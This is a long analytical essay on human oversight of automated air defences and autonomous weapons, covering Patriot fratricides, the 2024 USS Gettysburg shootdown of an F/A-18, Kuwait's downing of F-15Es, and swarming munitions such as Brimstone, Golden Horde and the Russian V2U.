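Hawley had long been making this case. A 1992 working paper warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened in Iraq. That is impressive, but a warning that something will eventually go wrong is hard to disprove, and Hawley admits that specialists in the field can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

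By 2017, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, because people are poor at staying alert while nothing happens and then stepping in within seconds. If he is right, even a well-trained crew may not be a dependable safeguard. In that case, limiting what the software may fire at would do more good than further training.

### What changed, and whether it was enough

Immediately after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission for each launch, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission, so this remedy in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

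The British remedies addressed the IFF failure that the Tornado's crew could not see. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. These changes are modest, but they don't depend on anyone staying alert. The Ministry of Defence said work on the recommendations was under way.

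The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army produced a software upgrade. It also added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post because it believed two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. It then tested the new arrangement with a unit that had trained until the summer of 2006.

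Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections. The test unit had completed its training without reaching the required performance. This also made the test weaker evidence, because nobody could cleanly separate the new system's faults from the crews' lack of skill. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the upgraded system required more from operators than the Army's training standard provided.

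Hawley attributes the lack of progress partly to bureaucracy. When a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme manager must plan a fix, and evaluators monitor the work. Evaluators can also report training faults to the commands responsible, but those commands don't have to reply. Project staff could therefore label a problem "training" and postpone it indefinitely. Hawley found that most of the problems earlier Patriot tests had blamed on training had never received any attention.

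By 2017, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, and begun using cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the software's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and people still left these jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still appeared in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley, the main source for both assessments, had campaigned for better training, so the Evaluation Center's separate finding is valuable support.

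Operators can also doubt the automation too much. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board rated eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles killed anyone in the coalition. A crew who had learned only to hesitate might have let one through. Hawley also warns that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who trust the automation too little. Crews need to practise with a mixture of real and false warnings and learn to tell them apart, because drills in which every warning is real teach people to fire, however many hours the drills last.

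### The Navy's version of the same job

Hawley compares the Army's new Fire Coordination Center to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser fitted with Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system. Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot with Aegis because the two systems do very similar jobs in different organisations. Both systems track objects, identify them and, in their most automatic settings, fire unless a person intervenes.

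The Army made automatic engagement the default and left a very small crew to supervise it. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells sailors that their own training never ends. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army tended to rely on the system's decisions, while the Navy tended to rely on people's.

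Organisation clearly affected how much checking crews did, but it may not explain the whole difference between Aegis and Patriot. Kahn and colleagues' own comparison shows that Aegis crews can switch on several automatic identification functions separately, while Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. Some of the Navy's greater human involvement may therefore come from the design of Aegis itself.

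The Navy manual advises sending as many air units as possible to a contact that does not answer an IFF query. But if time is short and the correct reply does not come, it tells the crew to assume that the contact is an enemy. The Patriot crew had a silent contact, little time and no aircraft to send, so they would probably still have fired if they had followed the Navy's advice.

Relying more on people did not prevent a worse accident. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending. The Patriot crews, by contrast, trusted software that was wrong. The 1991 manual came after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from it and is weak evidence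 of how crews thought beforehand.

These cases also can't tell us which service's approach was safer. That would require knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked and how often its crews corrected a mistake. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that an organisation can decide how much its crews question similar technology. The Navy's habits have not prevented all friendly fire. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts.

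## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired at two of the carrier's returning jets. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F just after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. According to published accounts, people on the Gettysburg decided that the aircraft were missiles and the captain decided to fire, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had accepted their software's label.

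The Navy released its command investigation in December 2025. The report runs to 152 pages, according to Air Force Times. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), it was the most heavily redacted of four reports on the carrier's deployment. The redactions include names and punishments. Press accounts of the report give a fairly clear timeline but do not identify who first classified each jet as a missile.

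### How friendly jets became unknown contacts

Aircraft from the Truman had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening. The Houthis launched drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

The ship could recognise a friendly jet by its IFF reply, by the position it reported over the Link 16 data network, or from the plan for the jets' return. None of these was reliable that night. IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. Link 16 had also deteriorated and had gone down for about three hours earlier in the evening. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the cruiser took no part in planning the strike. Sailors in its combat information centre,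 where the crew track and identify aircraft, did not understand the return plan. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

A new team took over the room while the jets were flying back, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members did not know about the IFF fault. Around the same time, the cruiser reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar on the carrier's early-warning aircraft malfunctioned. The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

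Before the Navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered a reason for that last step in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that with the strike group under attack, the defending ships had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under that rule, the ships would treat a friendly jet as an enemy if its reply never reached the screen.

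A missing reply is stronger evidence that a contact is hostile when friendly aircraft answer more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine in ten contacts approaching the carrier are friendly, the rest are missiles, and missiles never answer.

| Share of friendly aircraft whose reply gets through | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |

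A crew that believed 99 per cent of replies got through, when only half did, would be nearly certain of something that was probably false. The new team was in roughly this position. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, and Breaking Defense reports that they criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, except that the crew relied on the absence of a reply rather than on a recommendation from the system.

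### Two launches in about a minute

Air Force Times gives the launch times in Zulu (universal) time, which is three hours behind local time. The earlier times in the table also appear to be in Zulu time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches its planned strikes |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down |
| Shortly before 23:25 | The jets return, the cruiser's watch changes and its helicopter lands |
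| 23:25 to 23:26 | The cruiser fires two missiles; the first destroys a jet |
| 23:25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff sees signs that a supposed missile is a friendly aircraft |
| Soon afterwards | A voice on a radio circuit says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until almost 23:30 | The staff officer watching the battle gives no order to stop |

The crew also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

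Investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to engage, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". The published accounts do not show who advised him to fire or whether he approved the two launches separately, and they do not describe anyone in the room openly opposing him. Breaking Defense reports that crew at all levels missed warning signs or failed to voice concerns. But according to TWZ, people did call for a cease-fire, and others ignored or did not hear them.

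Eyer's unnamed sources described more disagreement. In his account, one operator on the cruiser received a valid IFF reply from the first jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar picked the jet up again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. A second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier also said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to be heard.

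The published accounts contain no official confirmation of these details. However, the details fit a finding quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. If Eyer is right, several people knew what the aircraft was, but the captain did not.

### Stopping the second missile

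Someone on the strike group's staff had evidence of the mistake by 23:25, which was either the minute of the second launch or the minute before it. The published times are not precise enough to show whether the evidence came before the launch. Investigators still concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the ship from firing at the second jet, so they evidently thought there was time to act.

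The second shot needed the captain's approval. It did not need approval from the admiral or the battle watch captain, the officer who followed events on the admiral's behalf, though either could have overruled the captain. The Navy calls this arrangement command by negation, meaning that a subordinate acts unless a superior says no. The captain approved firing on the wrong target, and nobody overruled him.

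Investigators criticised the battle watch captain for failing to order the ship to "break engage", hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then, the missile had almost certainly finished its flight. Holding fire would not have helped once the missile was in the air. An order to break engage is meant to end an attack already under way, but the published accounts do not show whether it would have worked on this missile.

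The second jet's crew had just seen the first missile explode. When another missile turned towards them, they used their afterburners to try to outrun it and considered ejecting. They then saw its motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft, and exploded in the water.

Someone may also have aborted the attack. The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024) relays a Fox News report that the Navy was investigating whether the missile's guidance had been shut off. The Washington Times later wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", without saying how. No other published account confirms this, and the jet's crew said the missile kept following them. A sailor on the cruiser could have acted without an order from the staff, but no public evidence shows that anyone did. The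 crew's flying, the missile's burnt-out motor and luck are enough to explain why it missed.

Earlier, in February 2024, a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake, but a fault in the ship's radar kept the missiles from reaching it, according to an article on Ubirata Online.

In the earlier abort calculation, one operator had too many weapons to check before they arrived. The Gettysburg had at most two missiles in the air, and many people were watching. One of them, a staff lawyer, noticed the mistake almost at once, but the warning did not lead to an order. More observers would not have fixed this unless one of them could stop the attack or reliably reach someone who could.

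### Failed equipment and failed teamwork

The Navy's summary in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists only human causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

There is strong evidence that the Gettysburg trained too little with its strike group. It had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. The Navy had also cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of a refuelling ship. One strike group official told investigators that the group never got the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

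But the equipment mattered too. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other types of ship besides cruisers, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, yet lists the IFF and radar faults among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. Perhaps "mechanical" excludes electronics and software here.

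Some of these causes have little to do with how people and machines shared the work. With better planning, the crew would have known when to expect the jets, whatever equipment they had. A change of watch at a bad moment and fatigue, which investigators thought may have played a part, would also have been problems on a ship with no automation.

The crew relied heavily on the IFF equipment to recognise friendly aircraft, which was reasonable only if they knew when it had stopped working. Nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the new team started its watch without knowing about them. The Tornado's crew in 2003 similarly did not know that their transponder was silent, because nothing in the cockpit showed it.

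In Eyer's account of the stuck message, a person did the difficult part, recognising the aircraft, and then relied on software to pass on the result. Eyer wrote that the Navy had known about the fault that held up the message since 2021. He also believed that the software had been delaying IFF replies and Link 16 position reports, and that the Navy had not told the ship. Fixing the software would not help if an operator said nothing, whereas retraining operators to speak up would help even if the fault remained.

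The captain receives most of the blame. Investigators said his decision was wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, but also that he had low situation awareness and his team could not help him regain it. These findings are compatible only if "available" includes facts that people around him knew and he did not. That standard is fair for the ship as a whole but harsh for a man with seconds to decide, although he was also responsible for how well his crew shared what they knew.

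Investigators spread some of the responsibility, finding that action at several levels could have prevented the shots. The fleet commander wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. The captain left command in January 2025, but accounts differ on whether this was punishment or the normal end of a two-year tour.

### Did the captain's approval protect anyone?

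The captain of the Gettysburg had the power to refuse to fire but ordered an attack on friendly aircraft, and the ship fired twice. This refutes the strong version of a common argument for having a human authorise every shot, which is that doing so always prevents attacks on the wrong target.

A rule requiring a captain's approval cannot guarantee that the captain understands the situation correctly, and the Gettysburg's crew discovered their mistake only after firing. A defender of human authorisation could reply that this was not real human control, since the captain did not know what was happening. The reply is partly right, because nobody would design a safeguard around a misinformed person. But it reduces the defence to the claim that well-informed authorisation prevents errors, which is almost true by definition.

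The third jet is the defenders' best evidence. The crew targeted it but did not fire, and the published accounts do not explain why. Someone may have recognised the jet or refused to approve the shot, but the warnings might also have got through by then, or the jet might have landed before anyone was ready to shoot. If a person did hold fire, approval control failed twice and worked once within a few minutes.

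### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es that were taking part in the war against Iran. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, quotes US Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences had hit them by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

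Early reports assumed that ground-fired missiles were responsible. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing people familiar with the initial incident reports, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S. Jets* relays that account and adds that Central Command would not comment on whether Kuwaiti planes were involved. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait shortly before, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge.

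According to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, investigators were looking at whether the identification equipment worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the American jets' routes, and whether the two sides could communicate. Radar signals and jamming may also have disrupted communications. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the latest official information, Congressional Research Service data from September, lists all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. Investigators do not appear to have published a cause.

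If the report about the pilot is correct, one person made the same mistake three times. Like the matching reports from two Patriot batteries in 2003, the three decisions were unlikely to be independent, because a pilot who has decided that a formation is hostile will probably treat every aircraft in it as hostile. Requiring approval for each shot adds little protection when the same person gives every approval based on the same belief. The same problem may explain the Gettysburg's second launch.

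### What these shootdowns can prove about automation

Both cases are evidence that a human decision to fire is not enough to prevent friendly fire, but not that software would have done better. As with Patriot, the public record leaves out the times when people or software correctly held fire, so a list of shootdowns makes any division of decisions between them look worse than it is.

It is also unclear how much of either decision was human. The Gettysburg's crew worked from a picture that software had assembled from faulty inputs. Public accounts do not establish whether radar operators, software or the pilot made the identification in Kuwait. Taking the captain out of the process would not have restored the missing IFF replies. An automatic mode set to attack any unidentified contact approaching the carrier would presumably have fired at the same jets, and perhaps the third.

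Eyer describes one automatic safeguard that can block a person's decision to attack but cannot start an attack itself. Before any launch, he writes, the ship's missile system sends an encrypted IFF query, and it will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. This safeguard does not depend on a tired crew noticing anything, though a false block could let a real missile through. It failed to protect the two jets because, by his account, the software was delaying some of the replies it needed.

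## Weapons that share out targets among themselves

The crews of Patriot and the Gettysburg had to judge each contact as it appeared. With some other weapons, people set priorities and limits before launch, and software decides in flight which weapon attacks which target. In effect, they authorise attacks on an area or a type of target instead of authorising each shot.

Britain's Brimstone missile, Russia's V2U attack drone and the US Air Force's experimental Golden Horde bombs all share out targets among themselves to some degree. Public accounts give much more detail about some of these weapons than others.

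| System | Fixed before launch | Decided in flight | What a person could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone, searching an area | The area, the kind of target, each missile's place in the order | Which vehicle each missile hits | No reported way to stop it after launch |
| Brimstone, laser-guided | The target | Only how to reach it | The attack, until impact |
| Golden Horde | Rules of engagement, approved behaviours, a fallback location | Which targets matter most, which bomb takes which | No reported way in two tests; in a third, a ground station could redirect the bombs |
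| V2U with a modem | Reportedly, an order among the drones | Reportedly, the choice of target | An operator could take over by radio |
| V2U without a modem | As above | As above | Nothing after launch |

### Brimstone's little-used autonomy

The Brimstone missile entered service in 2005, but its design dates from the Cold War. UST Media describes it as an answer to the threat of massed Soviet tanks crossing northern Germany. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, reports that a crew can either program the missile to search a set area for vehicles or designate one target before release.

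If a crew fires several missiles at once, the first attacks the highest-priority target and the second the next highest, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. Army Technology adds that the launch system can assign numbered targets to individual missiles. As described, the missiles don't have to communicate, because each one has its place in the order from the start.

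The Royal Air Force made little use of this over Syria and Iraq. Its rules of engagement required crews to identify the target by eye and lock on before launch, so UST Media expected them to use laser guidance, with a person in control from the choice of target to impact. The restriction makes sense because, as with Patriot's missile warnings, the same software would be wrong far more often on an Iraqi road than against a column of Soviet tanks. Nearly every vehicle in the search area around the column would have been a lawful target, while traffic on an Iraqi road is mostly civilian.

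CSIS gives Brimstone a hit rate of over 98 per cent in Libya in 2011, but that figure covers every mode of use, so it is poor evidence of how well the missiles divide up targets. The first operational salvo, on 15 September 2011, destroyed "seven or eight" armoured vehicles. Without knowing how many missiles were fired, nobody can tell whether two of them hit the same vehicle.

### What went wrong in the first Golden Horde test

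The Air Force tested Golden Horde on modified Small Diameter Bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) describes the first flight, on 15 December 2020, in which an F-16 dropped two bombs that could exchange data by radio. The bombs detected a device jamming satellite navigation. The rules a mission planner had loaded beforehand did not make the jammer a top priority, so the bombs' software picked the two top-priority targets instead.

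Neither bomb went to its new target. Inside Defense reported that an improper software load had prevented the bombs from receiving updated coordinates. The bombs had worked out the new assignments themselves rather than receiving them from outside, but the updates did not get from the processor that chose the targets to the system that steered. Brigadier General Heather Pringle, who commanded the laboratory, explained that the bombs could not accept updates from their own onboard processor, so the original flight profile never changed. Osborn, a defence journalist who quotes her, also reports that the test met nine of its 13 objectives.

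The Air Force said the bombs hit a "failsafe target location". The public statements don't make clear whether this was an empty spot chosen to do no harm, as the term suggests, or the bombs' original aim point. Inside Defense refers to preloaded destinations, and Pringle's account would fit either possibility.

The laboratory said it was very pleased, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the bombs had failed to hit the right target. Both descriptions are fair, because the software shared out the targets as intended but the bombs missed them.

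Later flights went better, after engineers had corrected the software and checked it in simulations that included the real hardware. On 19 February 2021, four bombs identified a target that appeared during the test, assigned themselves to several targets and hit them at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021).

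The third flight, on 25 May, brought a person back into the process. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports that a ground station sent six bombs in flight an order to attack a new high-priority target. This shows that people could redirect the bombs, but not that they could abort an attack. To call off an attack, a controller needs either an order to stop or a harmless place to send the bomb, and the Air Force did not report testing either.

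The laboratory calls these weapons semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules and use only an approved list of "plays", or group behaviours. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the bombs will not look for targets outside the criteria in their playbook. But almost any weapon follows rules that somebody wrote, so a better test is whether a person chose the particular targets. The published statements do not make clear whether a person chose the target that appeared in the second flight.

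The programme dropped 12 bombs over three flights, and the Air Force itself announced the results. The Air Force had no plans to field the technology on this bomb, and afterwards moved the work to a simulation programme called Colosseum. The flights show that bombs can divide up targets under test conditions, but there were far too few to measure how often the bombs would make mistakes.

### How much is known about the V2U

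Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the V2U in June 2025. It said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets by itself, according to a statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). Many of the later reports rely on Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who works closely with the military and has examined recovered drones. He is well placed to know what is inside them, but articles that repeat his observations are not independent of one another.

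People now have less control over the V2U after launch than they once did. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that an operator could fly the early version by hand over a mobile phone network. By September 2025, Beskrestnov had found at least three drones with no modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that drones recovered that October and November also had no modem. No one can abort a drone that has no means of communication, and an examiner can check directly whether a drone has a modem.

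The evidence on how V2Us share out targets is much weaker. The Straits Times describes drones whose wing colours show their place in the order. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. CSIS considers it plausible that the drones recognise one another by their markings, but says it cannot confirm this inference. According to Long War Journal, Ukrainian intelligence did not say whether the drones coordinate at all.

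The most cited case happened on 24 May 2025 in the village of Velykyi Burluk. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle and then dived at parked vehicles and people at a market. CSIS interprets this as the group abandoning its planned mission and choosing a new target without human help.

That may be right, but there are other explanations. Long War Journal suggests that either the software could not tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or someone had programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that nobody outside Russia knows what the drones were trained to attack. V2Us also still carried modems that spring, so an operator could have taken part. The attack was a software error only if the people who launched the drones meant them to attack something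 else. If they had marked such vehicles as targets, the fault lay in an instruction given before take-off, and better recognition software would only have helped the drones carry it out.

### What is a safe default for a weapon in flight?

Many machines can stop when something goes wrong, but a weapon in flight has to come down somewhere, so its designers must choose the least bad outcome in advance.

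The weapon can continue to its last assigned target. This is reasonable if a person approved the target recently and nothing has changed, but in the invented strike on the fuel store, it would hit the bus that had just pulled up. Diverting to a preset point avoids that if the point is still empty. McRell (2021) reports in *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* that the first Golden Horde drop took place at White Sands Missile Range, where the military controls access. In a war, a planner could choose an empty field in the morning and have no way of knowing that a family had stopped there by noon.

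Another default is for the weapon to destroy itself. According to Wikipedia's *Brimstone (missile)*, a crew can restrict Brimstone to an area and have it self-destruct if it finds no target there. Falling debris can still do harm, but usually less than an attack on the wrong vehicle would. Of these three defaults, self-destruction seems the best general choice where civilians may be present, but it also destroys weapons that had only a trivial fault.

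Each of these defaults needs a trigger. Golden Horde's fallback worked because nobody had to detect the error. The steering system received nothing new and kept the destination it had. Brimstone self-destructs if it finds no target, so a missile whose software misidentifies a bus as a tank carries on. Loss of contact is a useful trigger for a weapon that normally has a link, but a V2U without a modem is normally out of contact.

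A default for missing targets also doesn't help when a weapon fails on its way to a target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider, relaying The New York Times, reports that operators had sent the drone to that station and left software to choose the final target. The software was reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. This account comes from Ukrainian officials and people who examined the wreckage, and it does not identify the drone as a V2U.

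Calling off one weapon may not stop an attack if another can take over its target. Suppose an operator calls off a drone because a bus has arrived at its target. If the group's software treats that drone as lost, it may send another to the same place. The abort therefore has to apply to the target as well as to the drone, and the software must distinguish a weapon that failed from one that a person stopped.

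### Duplicated and forgotten targets

Without coordination, weapons will often choose the same target. If 12 weapons each pick one of 12 targets at random, on average about four targets will have no weapon assigned to them, while others will have two or more. A shared priority list prevents this only if every weapon's software produces the same list.

Suppose three missiles are to attack targets A, B and C in that order, with the first missile taking the first target on its list, the second taking the second, and so on. The second missile's sensor misses A, perhaps because a building hides it. Its list therefore begins with B, and it attacks C, the second target on that list. The third missile has the full list and also attacks C, which leaves no missile for B. Army Technology sensibly claims only that Brimstone's software reduces the probability of two missiles hitting one target.

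Two weapons may also hit one target intentionally, as in the third Golden Horde flight, when two bombs hit a single location together. A supervisor watching a screen could not tell that from a mistake without knowing how many weapons the plan assigned to each target. The number matters for safety as well as for avoiding waste, because someone who judged that one bomb would not endanger the house next door has not assessed the danger from two.

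Errors can also pass down a chain. The Straits Times reports that a V2U that loses sight of the drone ahead of it may act before its turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same. If that account is correct, the harm depends on the drone's position in the chain. In a group of seven, an error by the second drone would affect six assignments, while an error by the last would affect only one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six followers has a 2 per cent chance of losing sight of its predecessor, and that a drone that does so goes to the wrong target, as does every drone behind it. The chain would then average 0.41 wrong assignments per attack, more than three times the average of 0.12 if the followers acted separately with the same 2 per cent chance of error.

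### One error or twelve

A fault in the software or data that all the weapons share produces a different pattern. Suppose each of 12 weapons has a 2 per cent chance of choosing a wrong target. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹² = 21.5 per cent.

If all 12 weapons depend on the same software and a single fault makes them all err together, the chance of any error is only 2 per cent, but any error means that all 12 are wrong. In real weapons, errors are probably partly shared, as in the last row of the table.

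| Source of error | Strikes with at least one error | Strikes with 12 errors | Average errors per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% per weapon | 21.5% | Practically none | 0.24 |
| One shared fault, 2% per strike | 2% | 2% | 0.24 |
| Shared fault in 1% of strikes, plus 1% per weapon | 12.2% | 1% | 0.24 |

All three rows would be equally good under a safety requirement that limited only the average number of errors, but the operator's job differs greatly between them. The operator from the armed-aircraft discussion, who could check only four of 12 weapons in the last minute, would probably miss a single independent error. If all 12 share a fault, the first check can reveal it, provided the operator recognises what is wrong.

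Stopping the attack is then the harder part. The first check takes 15 seconds, which leaves 45 seconds for abort orders. If each order takes five seconds, the operator can call off at most nine weapons. A single order to the whole group could stop all those still in flight, so when weapons share software, a group abort matters much more than extra observers.

Comparing the weapons helps catch independent errors, because a weapon with such an error will disagree with the other 11. If all 12 share a fault, they will agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, like the matching reports from the two Patriot batteries.

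Trials are also bad at finding shared faults. Independent errors at this rate would show up in about one strike in five. A shared fault that appears in one strike in 50 has a 94 per cent chance of being missed in three flights and a 36 per cent chance of being missed in 50. Golden Horde's first flight exposed a fault that sent both bombs to the fallback location, but that fault blocked new choices, which is easier to notice than a wrong choice that looks plausible.

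Loading different software on different weapons would make them less likely to make the same error together, but more strikes would include a single error, and there would be more versions to test. This is worthwhile if 12 errors in one place are much worse than 12 spread over many strikes, which seems likely when the error is mistaking a market for a military target.

A shared fault can also affect more than one strike. In May 2025 Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2U drones a day. If they all carried the same faulty software, each could make the same mistake until somebody noticed the fault and replaced the software. Drones without a modem could be corrected only before launch.

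## One operator directing several strike drones, 2025 to 2026

The V2U's software reportedly picks its own targets, and operators cannot recall a V2U that has no modem. In a US test in January 2026 at Camp Blanding, a military training site in Florida, a person chose the targets and software handled most of the other tasks. One operator directed three armed drones against three targets, and the drones struck almost simultaneously.

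DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes a test on 8 January in which a small group of troops launched four first-person-view drones towards a column of inflatable tanks. A pilot normally steers this type of drone by watching its video feed. In the test, one drone acted as leader and guided the other three to their targets. Officials called this the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil, meaning the first to attack with live explosives.

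The test was part of a project called Swarm Forge. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, describes the project as a competition to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the drones at Camp Blanding had used AI, a Pentagon official did not specify.

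### Who did what at Camp Blanding

According to Auterion (2026), which supplied the Nemyx swarm software, the operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal force. Nemyx handled navigation, formation flying, deconfliction (keeping the drones out of one another's way) and the final approach.

*Pentagon's Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment* (Hambling, 2026) gives more detail, mostly from Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier. The operator clicked on each of the three targets. A central planning program organised the attack, but after the drones set off it only monitored them. The drones then exchanged data on their positions, their targets and whether they were still working, and coordinated with one another to attack in order of priority.

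By this account, the operator approved a list of three targets, and the software matched drones to targets and set the order of the strikes. The human role is clearer here than in the V2U reports, because a person looked at each target shortly before the attack. However, nearly all the public information about this division of work comes from the company selling the software.

Accounts also differ on what the troops did. Auterion says on its website that airmen, soldiers, sailors and marines "observed" the operation, while a copy of the announcement in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026) says they "conducted" it. The Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that special operations forces, Air Force bomb-disposal personnel and Marines had participated. This is the best official evidence available, and it means troops did more than watch. It does not identify the operator, who could have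 been a soldier or a company engineer. Like the commanders in DARPA's trials, an engineer who helped write the software would know its weaknesses, so their performance would be a poor guide to how an ordinary soldier would cope.

Auterion said the test proved that swarm tactics were "operational, not theoretical". Nathan Ecelbarger of the US National Drone Association, which helped run the test, was more cautious. He expected higher levels of command to have far more drones per person, perhaps hundreds, and called this an open-ended question that troops would have to answer by testing.

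Three hits in three attempts is a small sample. Drones that hit only 37 per cent of the time would hit all three targets in about one in 20 such tests, assuming independent errors. The targets were inflatable tanks on a military range, where an operator has little reason to doubt that a tank is a lawful target. Auterion's announcement and the accounts by DefenseScoop and Hambling give no figures for workload, mistakes or aborts, and none describes an attempt to call off an attack.

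### Counting targets instead of drones

Auterion has shown larger swarms. Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that at least 20 drones flew together during a military exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. In an image from the exercise, an operator has marked four vehicles, which the drones then engaged independently. A demonstration in Munich the next month used ten drones from three manufacturers, eight for attack and two for surveillance. Meier told Rozouvan that the software could support hundreds of drones. He told Hambling that the company was operating swarms of up to 22 and that the number was doubling every few months.

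How much an operator has to judge depends more on the number of targets than on the number of drones. If 20 drones attack four vehicles, a final 15-second check of each vehicle would take one minute. If 22 drones attack 22 separate targets, the same checks would take five and a half minutes. If those drones all struck at once, the first check would be more than five minutes old on impact.

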